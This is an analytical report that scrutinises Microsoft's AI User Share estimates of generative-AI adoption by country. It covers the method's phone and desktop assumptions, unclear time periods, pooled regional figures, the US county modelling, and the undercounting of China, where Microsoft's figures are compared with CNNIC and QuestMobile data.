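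How Microsoft calculates the regional average also matters. According to StatCounter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, StatCounter doesn't weight its data. This isn't a problem when comparing phones with computers within one country. But if Microsoft bases the ratio on all of a region's page views, the countries with the most traffic in StatCounter's sample will largely determine it. A small country could then get a ratio that mainly reflects its biggest neighbour.

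For American counties, Misra and colleagues replace web traffic with census data on how many people own smartphones compared with desktops and laptops. These data are better because they count people rather than page views, although owning a phone doesn't mean using AI on it. The census data improve only the comparison between counties, because the researchers then multiply all the county estimates by one number so that their average matches the national AI User Share. If the national figure is a fifth too low, the county average is too.

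### People who use AI on both devices

Adding the desktop and phone shares would count people who use AI on both devices twice, and neither the telemetry nor the traffic data show how many people do. Misra and colleagues therefore assume that AI use on computers and AI use on phones are statistically independent, meaning that someone who uses AI on a computer is no more or less likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. The share who use AI on both is then D × M.

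In the example, 14.7% of all working-age people use AI on a phone, so the formula assumes that only 14.7% of those who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone. That is hard to believe, because people who use ChatGPT at work can open the same account on their phones and already know what it is good for.

The researchers concede in a footnote that the two kinds of use are probably positively correlated and that this "could result in a slight overestimation" of AI User Share. The worked example shows how slight it would be:

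| Desktop AI users who also use AI on a phone | Counted twice and subtracted | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% (Microsoft's assumption) | 1.8 points | 25.1% |
| 50% | 6.1 points | 20.8% |
| 80% | 9.8 points | 17.1% |
| 100% | 12.2 points | 14.7% |

If every desktop user also used AI on a phone, AI User Share would equal the phone share, 14.7%. Complete overlap is unlikely, since some employers provide an AI tool that staff use only at their desks. But an overlap of half seems a cautious guess, and even then the published figure would be more than four points too high, so the error could be too large to call "slight".

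The possible error is largest when phone and desktop traffic are about equal and few people use AI. With a mobile factor of 1 and a desktop share of 2%, Microsoft's formula gives 3.96%. If the same people use AI on both devices, the share is only 2%, so the estimate could be almost double the true figure. With a mobile factor of 3, the phone share makes up most of the total, so assuming that phone and desktop use are independent can inflate the result by at most a third.

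AI User Share is not necessarily too high overall, because Microsoft also misses people who use AI only through services outside its list, and it may underestimate phone use. The overestimates and underestimates could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so to the same degree in every country.

### Running the formula backwards for the UAE

Microsoft has not published the device factor or mobile factor behind the UAE's figure of 64.0% for the second half of 2025, or the share of Windows users there who use AI. One can still choose a mobile factor and work out which desktop share would produce 64%, but the results only illustrate how the formula works and are not estimates of AI use in the UAE.

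With a mobile factor of 1, the phone share equals the desktop share, D. Under the independence assumption, the share of people who use AI on neither device is (1 − D)². This must be 36% for the UAE, so 1 − D is 0.6 and D is 40%. If the UAE's device factor is 1, the maximum, then 40% of its Microsoft users use AI. If the factor is 0.8, then 50% do.

A mobile factor of 1 is probably too low. Global Media Insight's *UAE Internet Statistics 2024*, a marketing agency's blog post, puts phones at 75.3% of the country's web traffic and computers at 23.7%, a ratio of about 3.2. A blog post is weak evidence for an exact number, and Microsoft would use a ratio that high only if the regional average were at least about 1.8. But the ratio makes a large difference. The last column repeats the calculation for the second quarter of 2026, when the UAE's AI User Share was 73.3%, according to RYT9:

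| Assumed mobile factor | Desktop share, second half of 2025 | Phone share, second half of 2025 | Desktop share, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 51.5% | 30.7% |
| 3.2 | 17.6% | 56.3% | 20.7% |

Microsoft's 64% for the UAE is compatible with a desktop share of two fifths or of less than one fifth. In the last row, the phone step adds more than 46 of the 64 percentage points. The UAE's wide lead might therefore reflect unusually high AI use on Windows computers, or it might largely reflect how much people there browse on their phones. Publishing the mobile factors would show which, and Microsoft could do so without revealing any telemetry because they come from StatCounter's public statistics.

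Overlap between desktop and mobile users adds to the uncertainty. If all desktop AI users also used AI on phones, the UAE's 64% would fall to 40% with a mobile factor of 1, but only to 56% with a factor of 3.2. Other countries' figures would fall too, so the UAE might still rank first.

### Trends and the plan for better data

Misra and colleagues defend the phone step by saying that it doesn't affect the desktop trends they estimate from Microsoft data and only gives a fuller view of AI use across devices. This is true of the desktop share, because Microsoft measures its rise or fall before multiplying it to account for phones.

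But Microsoft publishes AI User Share, not the desktop share, so readers don't see the trend that the defence applies to. In the example, suppose the AI share of Microsoft users rises from 25% to 27%. The desktop share then rises by 1.0 percentage point and AI User Share by 1.9 points, to 26.9%. With a mobile factor of 2.1, the same increase on computers would raise AI User Share by about 2.5 points. A country can therefore appear among the largest gainers in Microsoft's tables partly because its people browse a lot on their phones.

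The desktop share and AI User Share match more closely in relative growth. In the example, the desktop share grows by 8% and AI User Share by 7.4%, because a constant mobile factor mostly cancels out. The match is worse at high levels of use, where the formula subtracts a larger overlap. With a mobile factor of 1, the UAE's desktop share would have grown by 21% between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its published share grew by 14.5%.

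This assumes that the mobile factor stays the same. If it rose from 1.2 to 1.4 because people started watching more videos on phone browsers, AI User Share in the example would rise from 25.1% to 27.2% with no new AI users. If Microsoft instead keeps an old ratio, it will miss any real shift of AI use from computers to phones. Publishing the desktop share next to the final figure would let readers see which changes came from the telemetry.

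Misra and colleagues suggest adding web traffic data from Semrush or Similarweb, as well as phone-app data. Traffic data could show how visits to ChatGPT divide between phones and computers in each country, which is a much better guide than the split for all web traffic. App data would cover people who never open a chatbot in a browser. In the May 2026 issue, Microsoft said only that it expected to complement the measure with other indicators over time.

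Neither kind of data would solve the overlap problem, because separate counts of app users and website visitors don't show who is in both. AI companies could measure the overlap from accounts that people use on several devices. A survey could measure it with one question about whether people use AI on a computer, a phone or both.

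## Time periods, regional averages and precision

Microsoft's January tables compare the first half of 2025 with the second, but the exact months each figure covers are uncertain. The Associated Press dated the second-half figure to the three months to December. Microsoft (2026) also labelled the world's 16.3% "Q4 2025" in a press release for Switzerland. In the January report, Microsoft wrote that South Korea had climbed seven places "in just three months", although the report's table compares half-years.

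The earlier figure may cover more than six months. Misra and colleagues write in the technical paper that, unless noted, they pooled data "going back to late 2024", partly to even out seasonal effects. Their country table gives the same numbers that Microsoft later labelled as covering the first half of 2025. If those numbers include earlier months, when fewer people used AI, they understate use in the first half of 2025 and make the growth that followed look too large.

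This effect could be large for South Korea. Microsoft puts growth in the country's AI users at 81.4%, in a chart headed "H1 2025 to H2 2025". The heading must be wrong, because Microsoft's shares for those two periods, 25.9% and 30.7%, imply growth of only 19%. In the text, Microsoft measures the growth from October 2024, which would put South Korea's share in that month at about 17%. If the 25.9% is an average over the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025, and the share averaged 18% in the first three, the average for January to June 2025 would be 29.9%. South Korea's record gain of 4.8 points would then shrink to less than one point.

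Periods of different lengths also distort the pace of growth. The middle of the second half of 2025 is the start of October, four and a half months before the middle of the next quarter. If the 16.3% covers only October to December, the distance is three months. World growth looks quite different on the two readings:

| Change in the world figure | Points per month if 16.3% covers July to December | Points per month if it covers October to December |
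|---|---|---|
| 15.1% to 16.3% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 16.3% to 17.8% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 17.8% to 18.8% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On the first reading, growth sped up and then held steady, while on the second it spiked in early 2026 and then slowed. The first is more likely, because Microsoft kept the half-year label in the tables of its May 2026 issue. But in the same issue Microsoft describes the 1.5-point rise as growth "during the quarter" and Japan's 3.4-point rise as growth "over the past quarter". Japan gained another 2.2 points in the second quarter, according to figures in 凤凰网. On the first reading, its monthly gain was nearly the same in both periods, at 0.76 and 0.73 points.

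The length of the period would matter even more if Microsoft counted everyone who used AI at least once during it. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 use AI every month and 12 others use it in only one month of a half-year, two in each month. The share is 22% in any one month, 26% over a quarter and 32% over the half-year. Microsoft probably averages monthly shares, which would give 22% for both the quarter and the half-year, because it applies the 90-minute filter by month and plots three-month averages in the charts for China and Japan. Also, shares counted over the whole period should have fallen when Microsoft switched from half-years to quarters, but they rose by at least two points in all of the 25 leading economies. If Microsoft does average months, somebody who tries ChatGPT once in six months adds a sixth of a user to the half-year figure.

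### China at 15.4% and at 20%

The technical paper gives two figures for China's AI User Share in the same period. The country table lists it as 15.4%, while a chart of three-month rolling averages shows it rising from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. Both can be right, because a share that rises steadily from 8% to 20% averages 14%, close to the table's figure.

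Misra and colleagues use the 20% share from China's latest months to estimate that the country has more than 195 million AI users. The longer average of 15.4% would give about 150 million, a difference of about 45 million people. Using 20% would also move China from 61st to 45th in the ranking for the first half of 2025, but that would compare China's latest months with other countries' longer averages.

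The chart also casts doubt on the growth that Microsoft reported next. China's share rose from 15.4% to 16.3% in the January tables, but if it had already reached 20% by the middle of 2025, an average of 16.3% for the second half means that it then fell by several points. The January report mentions no such fall, and the researchers had written that the growth appeared to be sustained. Either many Chinese users stopped using the tracked services or the estimates are erratic, which is quite possible given how little data Microsoft has from China.

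### The 36 economies that share six estimates

Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate. Microsoft sorts the other 36 into six groups, pools each group's data and assigns the result to every member:

| Economies | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Places in the January list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 8.9% | 9.7% | 93–96 |
| Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Togo | 8.7% | 9.3% | 97–108 |
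| French Guiana, Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela | 8.3% | 9.0% | 112–115 |
| Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, DR Congo | 7.0% | 7.8% | 120–124 |
| Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda | 6.4% | 6.8% | 130–137 |
| Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 5.1% | 5.6% | 144–146 |

To get its own estimate, a country needs at least two million people and enough monthly traffic in Microsoft's data. Of the 36 without one, only French Guiana, Guyana and Suriname have too few people, so the other 33 must have too little traffic. Misra and colleagues don't give the traffic threshold, but it is very unlikely to be a fixed volume, because The Gambia has its own estimate with fewer than three million people, while Nigeria, with more than 200 million, does not. A footnote to the country table gives the reason as "insufficient telemetry coverage", which suggests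 that the test takes population into account.

The regional averages leave out countries that have their own estimates. The West African figure of 9.3% excludes Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and the Gambia, whose estimates are all higher, at 12.9%, 11.7% and 10.9%. Pooling presumably gives the most weight to the countries in a group with the most users in the data, so the 9.3% may describe Nigeria fairly well and Niger badly. Some groups also combine very different economies. Guyana, an oil producer with a GDP of about $20,800 per person, gets the same figure as Suriname, where GDP per person is about $5,500.

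Dividing the shared values by internet access produces some strange results. Uganda and Tanzania both have an AI User Share of 6.4% for the first half of 2025, but the paper's table shows 66% for Uganda and 23% for Tanzania among people who are online. Uganda's figure is higher only because its rate of internet access is much lower. The researchers leave the 36 economies out when they analyse AI use among connected people, but still print their figures in the table.

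All 36 economies without a national estimate are among the 55 below 10%, and they make up nearly two-thirds of that group. The technical paper marks them with a dagger, but the appendix to the January report does not. In the appendix, Togo is eleven places below Benin only because the two are tied and Microsoft lists tied economies in alphabetical order.

Journalists therefore need to check that a country has its own estimate before reporting on it. South Africa does, so IT-Online could reasonably report that the country ranked 46th of 147 in the first quarter of 2026 and that AI use there had risen from 21.1% to 23.1%. Ghana's figure is a regional average for twelve countries, so a similar story could not show whether Ghana was ahead of Nigeria or whether AI use in Ghana had grown.

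Some small countries are missing, including Iceland, Luxembourg, Estonia and Latvia. On a regional news page, Microsoft suggests that Estonia and Latvia have "similarly high levels" of AI use to Lithuania's 21.0%, but this is a guess based on their reputation for good digital infrastructure and tech-savvy people. Because of the missing countries, ranks are out of 147 economies rather than all countries, which matters near the top, where small rich countries do well.

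### Figures without error ranges

Microsoft publishes AI User Share to a tenth of a percentage point, and the technical paper's full table gives it to a hundredth. Neither the paper nor the January and May reports give an error range for any country.

Many places in the ranking depend on tiny differences. In January, Microsoft wrote that the Netherlands had passed the United Kingdom and listed it higher, though both were at 38.9%. In its May issue, Microsoft listed the same figures for the same half-year, but with the United Kingdom higher. Italy and Czechia, tied at 27.8%, also swapped places. If the other figures were exact, an error of up to two percentage points in the American figure of 28.3% could put the United States anywhere from 19th to 31st.

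A conventional margin of error would cover only the chance of drawing an unusual sample. If 30% of 10,000 sampled users visit an AI site, the 95% range is about 0.9 percentage points either way, and with a million users it is less than 0.1 points. The larger uncertainties come from the assumptions about phones, computers and people who don't share data. Microsoft could recalculate each country's figure with different assumptions and publish the range of results. Some of the errors from these assumptions would be similar in successive reports, so a two-point change in one country over time may be more trustworthy than a two-point gap between countries.

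The May issue links to a public data file but does not mention error ranges. It does not revise earlier results either, since its figures for the second half of 2025 match the January report's for all 25 leading economies. The September issue apparently did not revise the previous quarter's figures, since RYT9 gives the same 17.8% for the world as its starting point. Stable figures make comparison easier but don't show that the estimates are accurate.

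### County estimates for the United States

Misra and colleagues published their county estimates in May 2026 as technical report MSR-TR-2026-18. A photo caption in *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the map to the first quarter of 2026, which fits the national figure of about 31% that the researchers use.

The Bayesian small-area model behind them blends each county's own data with information from similar and nearby places. In simplified form:

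logit(AI share) = national baseline + age mix and county type + state effect + neighbour effect + noise

The logit of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps the estimated share between 0% and 100%. For example, a hypothetical baseline of 25% has a logit of −1.10. If the state effect adds 0.2 and the neighbour effect adds 0.1, the logit becomes −0.80, which corresponds to a share of about 31%. The neighbour effect makes the estimates for adjoining counties more similar.

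Microsoft infers people's locations from their IP addresses, which can place someone in the wrong county, especially near a border. The model allows for some of this error. Misra and colleagues replace a county's estimate with a simpler one, based on its age mix and state, when location errors or an implausibly high number of Microsoft users for its population make the original unreliable. They did this for 268 of 3,143 counties (8.5%), most of them small.

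The main result is a large gap between city and countryside. AI User Share is 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in "micropolitan" counties (non-metropolitan counties with an urban population of 5,000 to 49,999) and 16.2% in rural ones. Maryland, Utah and Texas have the highest shares of any state, while West Virginia and Maine have some of the lowest. In Minnesota, which ranks 38th, Axios (2026) reports shares of 28.4% in metropolitan counties and 13.1% in rural ones.

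AI use is also high in college towns. Of the 15 counties with the highest AI use among those with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports an AI User Share of 28.6% in counties with many people of that age, compared with 20.3% elsewhere.

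These patterns are plausible, but they partly result from the model's design, because it uses age and county type to predict AI use where data are scarce. A low estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, mostly reflects what the model learned from other rural places. The researchers then adjust for computer and broadband access, which probably widens the gap further. The gap still has a basis in real usage data, from which the model learned the relationship, but the smallest rural counties add little independent evidence for it.

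To test the model, Misra and colleagues removed each state in turn and predicted AI use in its counties from national patterns alone. For 1,602 large counties, the predictions differed from the full model's estimates by 2.0 points on average, with a correlation of 0.88. This compares the model with itself, because nobody has independent figures on AI use by county. In another test, they held out blocks of adjoining counties in the five most populous states. Information from neighbours reduced the error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but didn't help in Texas or New York.

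The researchers derived uncertainty intervals from 4,000 possible values that the model generates for each county's AI share. They don't include these intervals in the report, though they do include error ranges for a separate analysis of AI use and local industries. The county intervals would be useful, especially for rural counties, but they would be too narrow if they left out the uncertainty in the later adjustments and in the national figure that sets the overall level.

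### Our World in Data's version

Many readers will find the estimates through Our World in Data, which presents them as a chart with its own title and notes. On 21 April 2026 the page was titled *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). By mid-May Our World in Data had changed the title to "Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI".

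The new title is easier to read but less exact. It drops "selected", although Microsoft still counts only 19 services, and it uses "adults", although the estimates include people aged 15 to 17. In its April notes, Our World in Data wrote that it was unclear whether the 90-minute filter applied to time on AI sites or to all activity, and warned that the estimates leave out AI features inside other software. The May notes clarify what the filter covers and list all 19 services, but omit the explicit warning about other software.

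Both versions state that coverage is limited in "Russia, Iran, and parts of China", so the estimates for these places are less certain. The technical paper says "partly China", which more naturally means that data are limited for China as a whole than that they are missing from certain provinces.

Both also explain that some countries' figures are regional averages. By 8 June, Our World in Data had added that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and that several have identical values, so its chart now carries a clearer warning than Microsoft's January appendix. On 12 June, it updated the data to the first quarter of 2026, taking the world figure directly from Microsoft's report.

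## China, Russia, Iran and the tools Microsoft cannot see well

Telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, so Misra and colleagues warn that their estimates for these countries may be incomplete. China affects the world figure far more than the other two. The researchers estimate that 195 million people in China use generative AI, or 20% of its working-age population. This implies a working-age population of about 975 million, or 18% of the world's.

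Neither the January report nor the May issue repeats the warning. The January appendix lists the affected countries' figures in the same format as other countries'. In the May issue, Microsoft ranks Iran, Belarus and Russia among the fifteen economies where AI use had grown fastest since the first half of 2025.

| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
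| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Iran | 9.6% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.1% | – |

China's latest figure comes from The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The other values in the last column follow from the May issue's growth rates of 31.4% for Iran, 27.6% for Belarus and 24.6% for Russia. By this calculation, Russia's share rose by about 1.5 points in early 2026, after rising only 0.4 points between the two halves of 2025. The faster rise could be real, but with little data it could also come from a change in which Russian computers send records to Microsoft.

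The low levels may be partly real too. American AI services face restrictions in these countries, so people there have fewer good chatbots they can easily use. A low figure in this part of the world also doesn't prove that data are missing, since Ukraine has an AI User Share of only 9.0% and Armenia 6.6%, and neither country is named in the warning. Kazakhstan, however, has a share of 13.7%, against Russia's 8.0%, although its GDP per person is slightly lower than Russia's.

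### How missing records can lower an estimate

A small sample makes an estimate noisier but not necessarily too low. If Microsoft had records from only one in ten Russian computers, chosen at random, it could still estimate fairly accurately what share of Russian computer users visit AI sites.

The device factor is a bigger worry. If many computers send no records, Microsoft's count of active devices is too low, and so is AI User Share. In the invented country from the worked example, Microsoft counted 6.4 million Windows devices. If the records covered only half of those devices, the device factor would fall from 0.49 to 0.28 and AI User Share from 25.1% to 15.0%, with no change in how many people use AI.

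Whether this has happened in Russia or Iran depends on why the data are limited, which the technical paper doesn't explain. If people merely refuse to share optional data, Microsoft may still be able to count their computers. It would then blend the country's AI share with the global average, which would probably raise a low figure. If the computers don't contact Microsoft at all, its count will be too low.

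According to AIport, Anton Gorelkin, a member of Russia's parliament, argued that Microsoft has too little telemetry in Russia to draw meaningful conclusions because it left the market. Leaving doesn't by itself stop existing Windows computers from sending records, so this can't be the whole explanation. But he is right that the estimate is weak, and Microsoft could answer him by publishing how many Russian devices it observes.

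### The Chinese services missing from the list

The estimate for China has an additional problem, because Microsoft doesn't track several of the country's most popular AI services. The list of 19 leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Counting the use of foreign chatbots can't make up for this. China Daily (2025) reported that more than 90% of users chose Chinese models first in a survey by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that compiles China's internet statistics.

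Doubao is the most serious omission. TechNode (2026) gives monthly user numbers for May 2026 from QuestMobile, a Chinese company that measures app use:

| App | Monthly users | Does Microsoft's list name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | No |
| Qwen | 167 million | Yes, as Tongyi Qianwen |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | Yes |
| All AI-native apps | 499 million | – |

"AI-native" apps are built around AI, unlike AI features inside other apps or assistants built into phones. The three apps' users add up to 679 million, well over the total of 499 million, so many people must use more than one. Even if nobody used both Qwen and DeepSeek, those two would reach only 297 million people, so at least 202 million used an AI-native app in May 2026 without using either. Most of them probably use Doubao, though some may use ERNIE Bot.

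Kimi and Yuanbao fall outside QuestMobile's top tier, so they presumably have fewer monthly users than DeepSeek, which has 130 million. Yuanbao's user count would understate its reach, because people can also use the assistant inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app.

Microsoft's estimate of 16.4% for the first quarter of 2026 implies 160 million working-age AI users in China. Doubao alone had 382 million users a couple of months later. That figure includes children and pensioners, but these groups are far too small to explain the difference.

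Adding Doubao to the list would help only partly, because so much Chinese AI use happens on phones. The most detailed figures come from CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), its 57th report on the state of the internet in China. Among people who use generative AI there:

- 86.0% use an app
- 41.4% use an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device
- 33.7% use a website
- 24.7% use a "client" program, which presumably means one installed on a computer
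- 22.8% use an AI feature inside another mobile app

Even if no one used both a website and a client program, those two groups would make up only 58.4% of users. That leaves at least 41.6%, or about 250 million people, who use generative AI only in ways that Windows telemetry is very unlikely to record. Many of them may not have a computer. Nearly all Chinese internet users go online by phone, but only 32.5% use a desktop computer and 31.2% a laptop, so at least 36% use neither.

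Microsoft's phone step is supposed to add these people, but if Doubao's absence makes the desktop share too low, the phone share will be too low by the same proportion. The traffic ratio may also be wrong for a country where most people use AI in apps.

Moderate errors in both steps could produce a very large error in the result. With a mobile factor of 1, a desktop share of 8.5% would give China's 16.3%. If the true desktop share were twice as high, and people were 2.3 times as likely to use AI on phones as on computers, AI User Share would be about 50%. Microsoft doesn't publish the real inputs for China, so these are invented, but 50% is close to what CNNIC's survey implies.

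### Microsoft's figure and CNNIC's count

CNNIC counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of China's whole population. It defined a user as anyone who had used a generative AI product or service in the previous six months. CNNIC called random landline and mobile numbers in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China and interviewed people aged six or over. It then weighted the answers to match official population statistics.

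CNNIC puts the maximum error at 0.64 percentage points with 95% confidence. It doesn't report the number of people interviewed in its description of the method, but a simple random sample would need about 23,000 to reach that precision. Sampling error is therefore much smaller than the gap between CNNIC's estimate and Microsoft's. People may also misremember when they last used AI or disagree about what counts, and those who answer a stranger's call may differ from those who don't. CNNIC belongs to a state that promotes AI, and Microsoft has its own interest in AI adoption, so both estimates call for some caution.

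The two percentages refer to different populations, so 42.8% and 16.3% aren't directly comparable. CNNIC publishes its users' ages, which makes a rough conversion to people aged 15 to 64 possible:

1. 68.5% of the 602 million users are between 20 and 59, or 412 million people.
2. 26.4% are 19 or younger, or 159 million. If they are spread evenly over the ages from 6 to 19, about 57 million of them are at least 15.
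3. 5.1% are 60 or older, or 31 million. If half are under 65, that adds about 15 million.
4. The total is 484 million users, or about 50% of 975 million working-age people.

The assumptions in the second and third steps don't change the result much. If we counted only users aged 20 to 59, the share would still be 42%. Microsoft's figure of 16.3% corresponds to 159 million people, so CNNIC's count is about three times as high.

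AIport also compared the two sources, but it used CNNIC's 36.5% for June 2025 and Microsoft's 16.3% for the second half of that year. CNNIC's December count matches Microsoft's period better, and it makes the gap larger.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. CNNIC counts anyone who used AI even once in six months, while Microsoft probably averages monthly shares. CNNIC also includes assistants built into phones. It cites QuestMobile data showing that people use these for an average of 5.7 minutes a month, compared with 143.2 minutes for AI companies' own apps. QuestMobile's monthly app counts are closer to Microsoft's measure in both respects, and they don't depend on survey answers.

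Monthly users of AI-native apps grew by 85.4% in the year to May 2026, which means there were about 269 million in May 2025. Assuming that the age mix was always the same as in CNNIC's December survey, the three sources give these shares of the working-age population:

| Period | Microsoft | QuestMobile, monthly app users | CNNIC, any use in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 15.4% | 22% | 43% |
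| End of 2025 | 16.3% | – | 50% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.4% | 41% | over 58% |

The last CNNIC value uses a newer count of more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, from Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). This count is less certain than the December value. Xinhua's Chinese-language story, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes it as an estimate, and CNNIC released it in a separate report on generative AI.

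Different definitions could explain much of the gap between Microsoft's and CNNIC's figures in mid-2025. The app data give 22%, which is a little above Microsoft's half-year figure and even closer to the 20% that Microsoft's researchers reported for the latest months. This closeness may be partly luck, since the app data cover phone apps, while Microsoft's estimate starts from Windows computers.

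After that, monthly app use nearly doubled while Microsoft's figure hardly moved. Definitions can't explain this. If Microsoft had missed the same fraction of Chinese users throughout, its estimate would be too low but would still have grown at about the same rate as the other estimates. The most likely explanation is that most of the new users went to services and devices Microsoft doesn't observe. This makes its trend for China unreliable as well as its level, and the trend matters more because Microsoft publishes the series to show how AI spreads.

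The error is large enough to matter for the world figure. With 5.33 billion working-age people worldwide, raising China from 159 million to 484 million users in the second half of 2025 adds 325 million, or 6.1 percentage points:

16.3% + 325 million / 5,330 million ≈ 22.4%

The app data imply a smaller correction. They would raise China's share in the first half of 2026 from 16.4% to 41%, and the world figure by about 4.5 points. Either correction is larger than the 3.7 points of world growth that Microsoft reported from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The 22.4% figure combines a survey for China with telemetry for all other countries, so it is not a better estimate of world AI use. If surveys would also give higher figures in other countries, the true share could be higher still.

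### What DeepSeek's 89% is a share of

Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The report doesn't define "market share". It could be the percentage of AI users who used DeepSeek or DeepSeek's percentage of all visits to AI services. Under the first definition, the shares of all services could add up to more than 100%. Either way, the figure presumably covers only the services on Microsoft's list.

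This makes the Chinese figure misleading. Suppose 100 people use AI on their computers, of whom 60 use only Doubao, 36 use DeepSeek and 4 use other listed services. Microsoft would record 40 AI users and calculate DeepSeek's share as 90%, although only 36 of the 100 use it.

QuestMobile's figures suggest that DeepSeek's real share of the Chinese market is far below 89%. In May 2026, 26% of the people who used AI-native apps used DeepSeek, and 77% used Doubao. DeepSeek probably had a larger share in 2025, when it was newer and Doubao was smaller, and its share may be higher on computers than on phones. But if DeepSeek had held 89% of the whole market in late 2025, its share would have had to fall to 26% within months.

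If the 89% is a share of users, Microsoft's estimate for China is mostly an estimate of DeepSeek users. It implies that 141 million of the country's 159 million AI users use DeepSeek, which is close to the 130 million monthly users that QuestMobile later found for the DeepSeek app. This would also explain why Microsoft's estimate roughly doubled after DeepSeek's new model came out, much as CNNIC's count rose from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025. Microsoft's method could detect that increase because DeepSeek was on its list of tracked services, but it could not detect the later growth of Doubao. Misra and colleagues presented the 2025 jump as proof that their measure reacts quickly to events, but this is true only of events that involve a service they track.

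The Russian figure has a better basis in this respect because the list includes Yandex's Alice and Sberbank's GigaChat, but it is still probably too high. AIport points out that many Russians use AI through Yandex's browser, which Microsoft may not record as a visit to Alice.

DeepSeek can also have a high market share in a country but few users there. The table shows DeepSeek's market share multiplied by AI User Share, which again assumes that "market share" means a share of users. The percentages for Iran, Syria and Zimbabwe come from the Associated Press story published on ClickOrlando.

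| Country | AI User Share, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek's share of AI users | DeepSeek users among working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |
| Iran | 10.7% | 25% | 2.7% |
| Syria | 7.1% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Zimbabwe | 7.6% | 11–14% | 0.8–1.1% |

Outside China, only a few percent of working-age people use DeepSeek, even in the countries Microsoft singles out, though the missing data make these numbers rough.

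### DeepSeek in Africa

Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, but it didn't specify whether this compares shares of AI users or shares of all people. It most likely means that Africans who use AI are more likely to choose DeepSeek, which doesn't imply that a larger share of the population uses it. In Zimbabwe, DeepSeek's 11–14% of AI users comes to about 1% of the working-age population. If only 4% of American AI users used DeepSeek, that would be 1.1% of working-age Americans, because AI use is much more common in the United States.

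The African figures are also based on little data. The Associated Press named Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger as countries where DeepSeek had a share of 11–14%. Of these four, only Zimbabwe has its own AI User Share. Microsoft had too little traffic from the other three and used regional averages instead. Dividing this traffic among AI services makes the estimates even less certain, unless Microsoft also used regional averages for the DeepSeek shares.

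There are good reasons to expect DeepSeek to do well in Africa. Its chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. Microsoft adds, citing Bloomberg, that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships and telecom services. But that promotion doesn't show how many people started using DeepSeek. Microsoft's warning that DeepSeek could extend Chinese influence depends on that number, which for most African countries comes only from Microsoft's own sparse records.

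The Associated Press reported one more reason: in many places, DeepSeek was common where it was the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. If people use DeepSeek mainly because it came with their phone, Microsoft's data from Windows computers would miss most of that use, and DeepSeek's true share in Africa could be higher than reported. Microsoft's adjustment for phone use doesn't solve this, because it scales up the total number of AI users without showing which service they use on their phones.

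Income could also explain the correlation. Countries with many Chinese phones tend to have lower incomes, and a free chatbot is more attractive there whatever phone people own. A chatbot that comes with a phone may also gain many users who rarely open it, since Chinese users spend only a few minutes a month on built-in assistants. Data on monthly users and time spent, from a company that measures phone apps in Nigeria or Kenya, would be much better evidence than visits recorded on Windows computers.

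### Users who appear to be in another country

People in China, Iran and Russia often use a virtual private network (VPN) to reach foreign AI services that their government blocks or that don't accept users from their country. A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so a user in Tehran can appear to be in Amsterdam. AIport argues that Microsoft's data therefore counts this use in other countries and understates use in the user's own.

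The effect of VPN use on the estimate depends on how Microsoft determines a user's country, which the technical paper doesn't explain. Suppose a country has 1,000 Microsoft users in the data, and 200 of them use AI, 100 through a VPN.

- If Microsoft goes by the region set in Windows, the VPN makes no difference and the AI share is 20%.
- If it locates each visit by IP address, the 100 people remain in the country's data but look like non-users, and the share is 10%.
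- If it assigns the whole person to the country where the VPN server is, the share is 100 out of 900, or 11.1%.

The second or third case seems more likely than the first, because the same team used IP addresses to place people in American counties. But some VPNs affect only the browser, so Windows might still send its records from the user's real address. The size of the error also depends on how many people use VPNs for AI, and how often.

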